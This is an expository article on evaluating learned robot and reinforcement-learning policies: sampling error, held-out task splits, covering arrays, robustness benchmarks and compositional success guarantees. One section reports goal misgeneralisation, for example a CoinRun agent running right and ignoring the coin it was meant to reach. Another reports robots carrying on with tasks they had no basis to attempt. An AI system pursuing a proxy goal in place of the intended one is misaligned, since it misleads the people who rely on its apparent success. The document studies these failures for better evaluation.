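A confidence interval for a success rate is meaningful only if the population it refers to is defined. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela et al., 2025) first defines a distribution of environments, which can vary in objects, tasks, lighting and positions. The quantity to estimate is the policy's average score over that distribution, and the test environments are drawn from it at random.

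The maze test has no such draw. The 18 pairs are all the held-out pairs there are, and the layout never changes. If the trained agent always acts the same way in the same situation, its success rate on them is 10/18 with no sampling error at all. The interval matters only if we want to say something about cases that Jacobson and Xue did not test, and these can differ in several ways:

| What could vary | Number in the maze test | What testing more of them would show |
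|---|---|---|
| Trials of the same task | 1 per pair | Whether the agent completes that task consistently |
| Held-out tasks | 18 | Whether it can complete other combinations |
| Splits into seen and held-out pairs | 1 | Whether the result depends on which pairs the expert demonstrated |
| Training runs | 1 reported | Whether a retrained agent would do as well |
| Mazes | 1 | Whether the method works with other layouts |

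The pairs are not independent even as a sample of tasks, because they use only three starts, twelve goals and four doors. Half of the goals include the purple diamond, so an agent that could not open the purple door would fail all of those.

If results from the same start had a correlation of 0.2, the 18 results would carry about as much information as 18 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 9 independent ones, because each start has six held-out pairs. Five successes in nine trials give an interval of 21% to 86%. The 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation.

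### Why 30 trials of one task do not replace 30 tasks

Suppose that success rates differ between tasks with variance σ², and that the average rate is μ. If we test T randomly chosen tasks with n trials each, the variance of the overall score is

σ²/T + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²)/(Tn).

More trials per task reduce only the second term. With an average rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between tasks, the typical error would be:

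| Tasks | Trials per task | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30.9 points |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 12.0 points |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 5.6 points |

With a single task, even a million trials would leave an error of 30 points, because that task may be unusually easy or hard.

*Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) gives an example with real robots. Its method assembled a gear in 25 of 30 trials, with a Wilson interval of 66% to 93%. That interval applies only to gear assembly. The same method removed the lid from a dish in 20 of 30 trials, with an interval of 49% to 81%.

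Wang and colleagues checked whether they had run enough trials in their two-object family. With 5, 10, 15 and 30 trials per task, held-out success was 15.0%, 15.7%, 16.3% and 15.9%. Thirty trials were enough for those tasks and trained policies. The check does not measure how much the score would change with different tasks or new training runs.

Differences between training runs can add more uncertainty to a success rate than the limited number of trials. The orthogonal training set's 78.2% success rate comes from 48 tasks, 30 trials and three training seeds, or 4,320 trials if the evaluation followed the paper's usual protocol. If all of these were independent, the margin of error would be only about 1.2 points. But in the simplest task family, success over five seeds was 71.05% ± 5.00%. If that 5.00 is a standard deviation and the button family varies as much, three seeds give a margin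 of about 12 points. The true success rate could therefore differ from that of training on all 64 tasks by much more than the measured gap between 78.2% and 78.6%.

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, write the problem as

p(success | data) = ∫ p(success | w) p(w | data) dw,

where w stands for the trained network's weights. Ordinary trials estimate p(success | w) for one set of weights. The researchers acknowledge that their intervals leave out the variation in w, because measuring it would have required many expensive training runs.

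Some studies treat the training run as the statistical unit. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a language model designs a robot's learning problem, and each trial is a complete new round of design and training. Ten successes in ten such trials give an interval of 72% to 100% for the reliability of the whole procedure, not of one policy.

### How many successes 99% reliability takes

A policy with a true success rate of p has probability pⁿ of succeeding in all n independent trials. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99%, we need 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which requires at least 299 trials without a failure.

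| Reliability to support | Successes needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Supporting a success rate of at least 99% takes 299 trials if none fail and 473 if one does. In the maze, 18 successes in 18 trials would have supported a rate of only at least 84.7%. *Physical AI* gives a similar figure of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 trials, using a slightly stricter two-sided interval.

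The 299 successes must come from the population that the claim is about. Repeating one start–goal pair 299 times could show that the agent is reliable on that pair, but not that it can complete 99% of new combinations. The maze has only 36 pairs. With 12 goals, it would need at least 25 starts to provide 299 different pairs, even if the expert had demonstrated none of them, and those pairs would still share goals and doors.

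### Errors over a long task

High reliability is harder to achieve on long tasks. If a route has m transitions between hubs, and each succeeds with probability r regardless of what happened before, the agent completes the route with probability rᵐ.

ZALT averaged 33.4 transitions on held-out pairs, so a 55.6% success rate implies a per-transition success rate of r = 0.556^(1/33.4), or about 98.3%. The same calculation gives 99.0% for seen pairs. To complete 99% of held-out tasks, ZALT would need r to be about 99.97%, so its failure rate per transition would have to fall from 1.7% to 0.03%, a factor of nearly 60.

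These figures are only a rough guide, because the transitions are not independent. Some failures may also happen before the agent moves, if the search finds no route or picks an impossible one. If ZALT had a workable plan for 14 of the 18 pairs and completed 10 of those, its success rate per transition would be 99.0%, the same as for seen pairs, and better planning would help as much as better control. Planning can clearly determine the outcome, since breadth-first search failed on all 36 pairs.

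Tasks also share the same hop policies. If one policy cannot get through a doorway, every route through that doorway fails, and other routes are unaffected. In the extreme case, ten pairs would succeed every time and eight would each contain one transition that never works. The overall score would still be 55.6%, but almost every transition would always work, and fixing the few that fail would make every pair succeed.

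Within a run, one error can make the next more likely, for example when the agent ends a hop in a slightly unfamiliar position, but a policy may also recover from a small mistake before it matters. Researchers could distinguish occasional errors from permanent ones by running each pair several times with small changes to the starting position. Most pairs should succeed on some attempts and fail on others if the errors are occasional, whereas each pair should either mostly succeed or mostly fail if they are permanent.

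### How the split changes the score

Jacobson and Xue paired each of three starts with six of the twelve goals. There are 924 ways to choose six goals from twelve, so there are 924³, or about 789 million, possible splits. They tested one split, and others could be easier or harder.

A random split would change what is tested as well as how difficult the test is. Each goal would have a one-in-eight chance of being held out from all three starts, so on average 1.5 of the twelve goals would have no successful demonstration, and 4.5 of the 18 held-out pairs would require an order of diamonds that the expert had never shown. A single score that combined these pairs with the other held-out pairs would be hard to interpret. Jacobson and Xue's structured split avoids this problem because its demonstrations include every goal. It tests a particular ability, whereas a random split estimates performance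 on a typical choice of demonstrations.

Reporting results by distance from the training data is also useful. ZALT succeeded on ten of 18 held-out pairs. Six of the 18 have a goal with two successful demonstrations, and the other twelve have a goal with only one. The ten successes could include anywhere from four to ten of the twelve harder pairs, a success rate of 33% to 83%. Wang and colleagues' seen-pair count is a similar measure for button tasks, but some groups with the same count contain fewer than ten held-out tasks, so their averages are uncertain.

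A pair that looks new in the task table may not be new to the agent, as the leaked test pairs in D4RL showed. The held-out set also changes whenever the training set does. If one policy trains on 16 of the 64 button tasks and another on 32, their held-out sets differ, and the second set may be easier because more of its pairs are familiar. A fairer comparison would exclude the same tasks from both training sets and score both policies on those tasks.

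A second split for the maze would be easy to design by swapping the seen and held-out pairs. Each start would again have six goals, every goal would have a demonstration, and any two starts would share two goals. This would require 18 new demonstrations and another round of training. Together, the two splits would test all 36 pairs as held-out tasks. A large difference between the two scores would suggest that the first result depended on the choice of pairs, although two splits are too few to measure the variation well.

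The success rate on seen tasks should be reported alongside the held-out rate for every split. A policy that completes 56% of held-out tasks and 100% of seen ones fails only on new combinations, but one that completes 56% and 72% often fails even at tasks that were demonstrated.

### Choosing test combinations with covering arrays

Software testers also face too many combinations to try. They often use a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors appears at least once. The number t is the array's strength, so a pairwise plan has strength 2. *A Hybrid Q-Learning Sine-Cosine-based Strategy for Addressing the Combinatorial Test Suite Minimization* (2018) contrasts this with an orthogonal array, which must also be balanced, like the orthogonal training sets. Covering arrays are possible in more situations because they don't have to be balanced.

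A maze task has three factors: the start, the first diamond and the second diamond. This plan covers every pair of values with 12 of the 36 tasks:

| First diamond | Then red | Then blue | Then green | Then purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | Start 0 | Start 1 | Start 2 |
| Blue | Start 0 | – | Start 2 | Start 1 |
| Green | Start 1 | Start 2 | – | Start 0 |
| Purple | Start 2 | Start 1 | Start 0 | – |

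Each order of diamonds appears once, and each start appears once in every row and column. If the agent always fails at red then blue, or always fails when it begins at start 1 and needs green first, this plan will reveal it.

A zero-shot test must also exclude demonstrated tasks, which can rule out a plan this small. In the button family, both requirements are easy to meet. Changing the button in each task of the 16-task orthogonal training set to the next one, and the last button to the first, gives 16 held-out tasks that again include each pair exactly once. They would be a balanced sample of the 48 held-out tasks and require a third as much testing.

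Covering arrays can also measure how far a test is from the training data. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes set-difference coverage, which compares the combinations in one dataset with those in another. The 16-task orthogonal training set contains every pair that appears in the held-out tasks, while the four diagonal tasks lack 36 of the 48 pairs, or 75%. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues applied combinatorial coverage to images of handwritten digits to choose test sets that put more stress on a model and training sets that made it more robust.

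The main weakness of a pairwise plan is that it can miss failures that need three or more particular values. The plan above never tries red then blue from start 1, so it would miss a failure that occurs only there. If one of the 36 tasks, chosen at random, is faulty, a plan with 12 tasks has a one-in-three chance of including it. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives an example with three-valued factors where finding every failure caused by three or four values could take up to 81 tests. Nine tests are enough to cover all pairs of values for four such factors.

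Pairwise testing works well for ordinary software because most failures involve only a few factors, but this may not be true of neural networks. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) therefore recommends adding other methods, such as random sampling, to catch failures that depend on more factors than the array covers.

Using a covering array also means assuming that one test is enough to expose a fault. If the agent fails at a pair only half the time, a single test misses the problem half the time, while five independent tests all miss it about 3% of the time. Covering arrays are better for finding weak combinations than for estimating an overall success rate, which normally requires tasks drawn at random from a defined population.

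### Recent guidance on testing robot policies

Barreiros and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 real and 200 simulated trials for each policy, task and test condition. They tested all the policies in random order from each real starting arrangement, and the evaluators did not know which policy was running. To put the objects back in the same places, the evaluators used an image of the desired scene laid over the live camera view. A separate group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of them. Many of the differences between policies were detectable only with more trials than robotics papers usually run, and the researchers warn that many papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

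The uncertainty in a held-out success rate can be shown as a distribution of plausible rates. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, s successes in n trials give a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution. For ZALT's held-out score this is Beta(11, 9), with a 95% range from about a third to three quarters. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses the same method and notes that the distribution reflects the number of trials, not the variation between tasks. Pooling trials from several tasks still doesn't account for that variation, so it gives a precise average for those tasks but little information about new ones.

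*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robots with multi-fingered hands, proposes sample sizes for different claims. Of the 113 methods it covers, 89 were tested on real robots, and 19 of those papers never give the number of trials. Where papers report trials per task or condition, the most common number is ten. The survey recommends:

| Claim | Recommended sample |
|---|---|
| One success rate, to within 10 points | About 100 trials |
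| A 20-point difference between two policies | 57 matched pairs of trials |
| A success rate on unseen objects, to within 10 points | About 93 objects |

The distinction between trials and tasks matters in the last row because the sample size for a claim about new objects is the number of objects. By the same reasoning, estimating the success rate on new combinations to within 10 points requires about 93 held-out combinations, five times as many as the maze has.

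The 57 pairs come from the formula

n = [1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − δ²)]² / δ²,

where δ is the difference in success rates and d is the share of trials in which only one of the two policies succeeds. The survey assumes that d is 0.3, and the requirement rises to 96 if d is 0.5. For a difference of 50 points, like the one between ZALT and DQN+BC, the formula gives only 14 to 17 pairs. Eighteen tasks can therefore be enough to compare two very different methods, even though they are too few to measure either one precisely.

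Comparing two policies on three tasks under the full protocol would take 942 real trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs and scoring. The survey does not include results from running the full protocol.

Trials are easier to run in simulation, but the same distinctions apply. *RoboLab* (2026) runs ten trials per task, which gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points for a task with a 50% success rate. It recommends at least 100 trials per task for claims about individual tasks or about differences of less than 10 points between policies.

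Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials by checking results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. The stopping rule has to account for the repeated checks, because stopping an ordinary test as soon as it looks significant would produce too many false positives. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that needs 10 to 50 trials and saves up to 32% of them. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder et al., 2026) extends the approach to graded scores, which give credit for partial progress. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this reduced real-robot trials by about 45%, and in one comparison 18 graded trials were enough where success or failure alone needed 80. In the maze, a graded score could count the keys, doors and diamonds the agent handled correctly. This could show which method gets further, but an agent could have a high average score and still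 rarely finish.

Simulated trials can replace some real ones if their results agree closely. Badithela and colleagues pair real trials with simulated ones and use the differences to correct the simulator's bias. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the correlation is high, and not at all when it is near zero.

Scoring rules can matter as much as sample size. In *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, leaving out any single task changed no policy's score by more than 1.4 points. Changing the time limit had a much larger effect. When policies had to finish in roughly the expert's time, π0.5 led with 14.6%, and OpenWAM scored 8.3%. With three times as long, OpenWAM led with 29.1%, and π0.5 scored 24.9%. The longer limit changed the order of 12 of the 28 pairs of policies. The maze's 400-step limit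 is a similar choice, and researchers should fix such limits before they see any results.

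## Failures that a held-out success rate can miss

More trials make a held-out success rate more precise, but they can't reveal a weakness that none of the test tasks exposes. In Jacobson and Xue's maze, for example, the barrel never moves, so an agent that had learned to drop diamonds at a fixed grid position would do as well on all 36 start–goal pairs as one that had learned to find the barrel.

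In experiments, some agents with high scores pursued the wrong goal or depended on a fixed camera position. Testing each subtask from every state where it may start can rule out some failures of this kind, and the results combine into a guarantee for the whole task.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end in all 100,000 training levels. After 200 million steps of training, the agent finished such levels competently. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

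This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal, which coincided with the intended goal during training but now differs from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin as its example.

It can be hard to tell which proxy an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned to move right. But the part of the agent that estimates values gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies.

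In another test, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents trained on two goals also kept some preference for the first goal's features, even when the second goal did not share them. A high success rate on the current goal therefore does not show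 that the effects of earlier training have gone.

### When new combinations separate two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define when a task can tell a proxy from the true goal. Let V(π; θ) be the average return of policy π in task θ under the true goal, and Ṽ(π; θ) its average return under the proxy. The task is non-distinguishing if

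argmax Ṽ(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V(π; θ),

which means that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly therefore gets a perfect score on any set of non-distinguishing tasks, however the researchers divide them into seen and held-out ones.

Suppose CoinRun levels combine ten terrains with ten groups of enemies, and the coin is always on the right. If researchers train on 20 of the 100 combinations and hold out the other 80, an agent that ignores the coin and runs right would pass all 80. Testing on new combinations of terrain and enemies cannot show whether the agent is seeking the coin, because neither affects where the coin is.

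Varying the coin's position helps only if the held-out levels break the link between that position and the rest of the level. If the coin is on the right in every forest level and on the left in every desert level, the agent can choose its direction from the terrain. Testing it on a forest level with new enemies and the coin on the right would not reveal this, but moving the coin to the left would, even though the agent has seen both forests and left-hand coins in training. The cube–plate tests on pretrained robot models break such a link, because their held-out tasks pair colours that the demonstrations never paired.

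A few distinguishing levels may not be enough to change what an agent learns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible return can therefore produce such a policy whenever α ≤ ε. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed about 1% distinguishing levels in one of their environments and about 10% in the other two.

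Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained more often on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return. If the agent ignores the true goal, these tend to be levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy, so fewer distinguishing levels were needed. In a maze where the proxy goal was to reach a corner, 1% distinguishing levels was enough, instead of 10%. The method depends on estimating the shortfall well, and in a task with keys and chests one version did worse than ordinary training. It also needs a simulator and a reliable reward. With a fixed set of demonstrations, someone has to record the expert in situations where the two goals differ.

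Training need not cover every possible situation, but the amount of variation needed depends on the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, however, kept heading for the corner until the cheese's training positions covered quite a large region.

The test can also miss the problem if few of the held-out tasks would reveal it. If the coin is away from the right-hand end in only 4 of 80 held-out levels, an agent that ignores the coin can still score 95%. Success on those four levels should therefore be reported separately.

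### Changes in position, appearance and wording

A robot policy can have the right goal and still depend on details that stay the same throughout the test. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) distinguishes between image features u, which should determine the action, and v, which only accompany it in the demonstrations. For example, u might be an object's shape and position, and v the background. The action a should satisfy P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), so changing v alone should not affect it.

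LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks, hardly tests generalisation. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with object positions shifted too little for a person to see. The paper tests OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which all score above 90% on LIBERO. When the objects were moved further or the task was slightly changed, success fell to or near zero in most cases. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded in 38% of trials in one group of tasks after the objects moved, while the other two models scored 0%.

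*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of the same tasks one at a time. The table shows success rates in per cent for five of its ten models.

| Model | Original | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
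| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Moving the camera or changing the robot's starting pose lowered success by an average of about 60 points across all ten models. The original score did not predict which models would still perform well. π0 scored nearly nine points higher than π0-FAST on the unchanged tasks but about 50 points lower after the camera moved. The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT had almost equal original scores, but the one with a wrist camera did far better when the outside camera moved.

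The models coped relatively well with new wording, but partly because they made little use of the words. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks when the instruction was blank. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, which is another case of the vision shortcut. A test of rewording should therefore also include instructions that require a different action, because a policy that ignores language passes a test that only rewords the instruction.

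Newer models are much more robust. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on the official demonstrations succeeds 98.2% of the time on the original tasks and 87.8% of the time across the LIBERO-Plus changes, where it beats π0.5 by 2.1 points. But the changes still increase its failure rate nearly sevenfold, from 1.8% to 12.2%, and it still struggles with new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects.

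Several conditions can also change at once. Fei and colleagues measure the interaction between two changes as a covariance among successful trials. If s₀₀ is the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one, and s₁₁ the rate with both, their measure is zero when

s₁₁ = s₁₀ × s₀₁ / s₀₀.

If changing the camera and changing the starting pose affected OpenVLA-OFT independently, its success rate with both changes would be 0.597 × 0.372 / 0.971, or about 23%. A lower result would mean that the two changes together do more harm than their separate effects predict. The same comparison would work for a held-out combination of subgoals and a moved camera, which is closer to what a robot would meet in use than either change alone.

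Better-balanced demonstrations can reduce this dependence. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with one background colour. The researchers identified the demonstrations that caused failures and rebalanced the data. The resulting policy succeeded in 84% of trials.

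### When one skill ends where the next cannot begin

A robot may pick up a cup reliably and pour from a cup reliably, but fail to do both because it picks the cup up by the rim. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) gives each skill an initiation set, the states from which it can succeed, and a termination set, the states in which its successful runs end. Skill B can reliably follow skill A if

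termination set of A ⊆ initiation set of B.

Testing the skills separately can miss a violation of this condition. Suppose pouring always fails when the robot holds the cup by the rim and otherwise succeeds. If the robot holds the rim in 5% of the starting positions used to test pouring, the pouring skill scores 95%. But if 40% of successful picks end with the robot holding the rim, pouring succeeds only 60% of the time after a successful pick.

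A held-out test of whole tasks can detect failures at the hand-off from one skill to the next, but only for the hand-offs in its tasks. With five skills, there are 20 possible hand-offs from one skill to a different one, and a three-skill task includes only two of them. A policy can therefore succeed on several new sequences and still fail on one that requires an untested hand-off.

Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, measure hand-offs by comparing a skill's success rate after the previous skill with its success rate alone. They also train each skill from starting states that cover those in which the previous skill ends. For a robot arm, they run the finished skill 500 times, save the full simulator state at each success, and start the next skill's training from those states.

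Their navigation experiment shows that an agent can succeed far less often at a whole task than at its parts. The researchers trained one skill for walking to a target within a room and another for crossing a doorway, each until it had succeeded in 95% of its last 200 training episodes. They then combined the skills, using hand-written plans, in ten new four-room layouts. The agent reached its goal in 55.5% of trials, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with 2.0% for an agent without separate skills.

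A direct route to the opposite room uses five skills in a row: walk, cross, walk, cross, walk. If each skill succeeded independently 95% of the time, the full route would succeed 77% of the time, and nearer goals would raise the average. At least one skill must therefore have done worse in the new layouts than in training. Unfamiliar rooms are a plausible cause, because the walking skill was trained in only one room. The hand-off between skills may not be the cause, because the doorway skill was trained from the cell where the walking skill stops, facing every direction. Testing each skill alone in the new layouts would distinguish the two explanations.

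Matching each skill to the next may not be enough in a long chain. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) points out that end states can drift gradually until a later skill fails. Its method ends each skill in a state from which all the remaining skills are likely to succeed. *BOSS* (2025) notes that existing methods for linking skills assume the robot can reach suitable starting states and developers can keep fine-tuning the skills.

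### Damage, broken rules and near misses

If success is judged by the final state, a robot that puts bread on a plate gets the same score whether or not it knocked over a glass on the way. One way to measure damage is to record the state of every object before and after the run and list the changes that the task did not require. An expert's run of the same task provides a baseline, since some changes are unavoidable. Cameras may miss damage from excessive force, so the test should also record the largest contact force.

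Some broken rules leave no trace in the final state. For example, a robot could carry a knife past someone's face and then put it in a drawer. The test can record such violations by adding a marker b to the state s, with b = 0 at the start and b = 1 from the first violation onwards. Success then means reaching the goal with b = 0. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) note that expanding the state in this way can turn many rules about a whole run into conditions on its final state. Some tests already account for violations. Wang and colleagues counted same-container violations, and the maze test ends the run after a wrong key.

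Detecting near misses requires a measure of distance as well as a marker. For each run, the test could record the smallest gap between the robot and anything it must not touch, then report how often that gap falls below a safe limit. Two policies that each succeed in 20 out of 20 trials may differ greatly on this measure.

Adding small random errors to the robot's actions can show whether near misses matter. Neary and colleagues did something similar in a simulated labyrinth where touching lava ends the task in failure. They gave each action a 10% chance of producing the effect of a different one. One policy for crossing a room with lava reached only 88% success after 500,000 training steps, which the researchers attribute to these random errors. Without the errors, a route along the edge of the lava would look as good as one that stays well away.

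### Tasks that the agent should decline

An ordinary success rate covers only tasks the agent is supposed to complete, so it cannot show whether the agent would stop when it has no basis for continuing. Zhou and colleagues give examples of models that do not stop. After the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still put the dressing in the basket.

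To test whether an agent declines tasks it cannot do, evaluators can let it refuse and mix ordinary tasks with ones that have a missing object, a meaningless instruction or a subgoal that appears in no demonstration. They should report how often the agent attempts tasks it should refuse and how often it refuses tasks it could have completed. The ordinary tasks should include held-out combinations of familiar subgoals. Otherwise an agent could score well by refusing everything new, including the combinations it is meant to generalise to.

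The two rates can be combined into one score by giving 1 point for a success, 0 for declining and −c for a failed attempt. An agent with a probability p of success should then attempt the task only if p − c(1 − p) > 0, or

p > c / (1 + c).

If a success earns one point, a failure loses four and a refusal scores zero, the agent should attempt only tasks with more than an 80% chance of success. ZALT succeeded on 10 held-out pairs and failed on 8, so it would score 10 − 4 × 8 = −22, worse than if it had refused all 18. It would score 10 if it could recognise the eight failures in advance and refuse them. ZALT can already decline a task, but only when it finds no route to the goal.

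Other agents estimate feasibility directly. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an estimator that lets an agent reject a proposed target it cannot reach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention another approach, in which the agent detects an unfamiliar situation and accepts a penalty to ask an expert.

### Combining guarantees for subtasks

Testing every combination of subtasks is impractical, but it may be possible to test each subtask thoroughly and calculate what the results imply for the combinations. Neary and colleagues call this verifiable compositional reinforcement learning. For each subtask, they specify a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit, and train a separate policy to get from any entry state to an exit state within that limit.

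Their theorem has two conditions. The exit states of one subtask must either all be entry states of another or have none in common with them. And each subtask's policy must succeed with probability at least p_c from every one of its entry states, not just on average. For a fixed sequence of m subtasks, the theorem then gives

P(whole task succeeds) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.

More generally, a plan's next subtask may be random or depend on where the last one ended. The bound is then the plan's success probability in a simplified model where each subtask succeeds with probability exactly p_c.

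The proof adds one subtask at a time. Suppose the agent completes the first l subtasks with probability at least p₁ × … × pₗ. When it does, it is in an entry state of the next subtask. The next policy succeeds with probability at least pₗ₊₁ from every entry state, so the agent completes l + 1 subtasks with probability at least p₁ × … × pₗ₊₁. This argument does not assume that errors are independent, because an earlier subtask can affect a later one only through the state in which it ends, and the second condition covers every such state.

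In the labyrinth, the planner used the bound to choose a route. The required success rate was 95%, but the shortest route crossed the room where the policy reached only 88%, so the bound for that route could be at most 0.88 even if every other subtask were perfect. The planner therefore switched to a longer route with five subtasks and required about 99% success on each, which met the requirement because 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. The measured success rate of the whole system closely matched the predictions.

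Neary and colleagues also built four labyrinths from the same six types of room. The agent had already learned every type of room it needed for the fourth labyrinth in the other three. Without the agent taking a step in the new labyrinth, the method found a route and predicted that the route would meet the 95% requirement. This zero-shot generalisation came with a predicted success rate for the new combination, which none of the held-out tests provide.

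The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the p_c values. Neary and colleagues estimated each one from 300 runs with randomly chosen entry states. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, suggests adding a confidence range to such estimates. To be 95% confident in five bounds at once, we can allow each a 1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 300 runs of each subtask succeed, the lower bound on the success rate is then only 98.5% per subtask, or 92.6% for the whole route. Raising the bound for the whole route to 95% would take 449 runs of each subtask without a failure.

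Testing from random entry states can also hide one from which the policy often fails, as in the pouring example, so researchers need to test each entry state or have another reason to believe the policy will succeed from the worst one.

The first condition can be hard to meet with learned subgoals. ZALT's hubs probably violate it, because some of them group together moments when the agent holds different keys. The labyrinth subtasks avoid this problem because people specified their entry and exit states in advance. The theorem covers only what those specifications include, so if every test of a subtask uses the same camera position, or counts reaching a proxy as reaching the goal, the combined guarantee has the same gap.

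The length of the subtasks affects how many test runs are needed. Guaranteeing a 95% success rate on a maze route with 33 hops requires each hop to succeed about 99.84% of the time. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence for each hop takes 1,928 runs per hop without a failure. If the subtasks were the six trips with keys and diamonds, each would need a 99.15% success rate, which takes 351 runs without a failure to confirm. Longer subtasks therefore require fewer runs to verify a single route, but shorter ones can be reused in more combinations.
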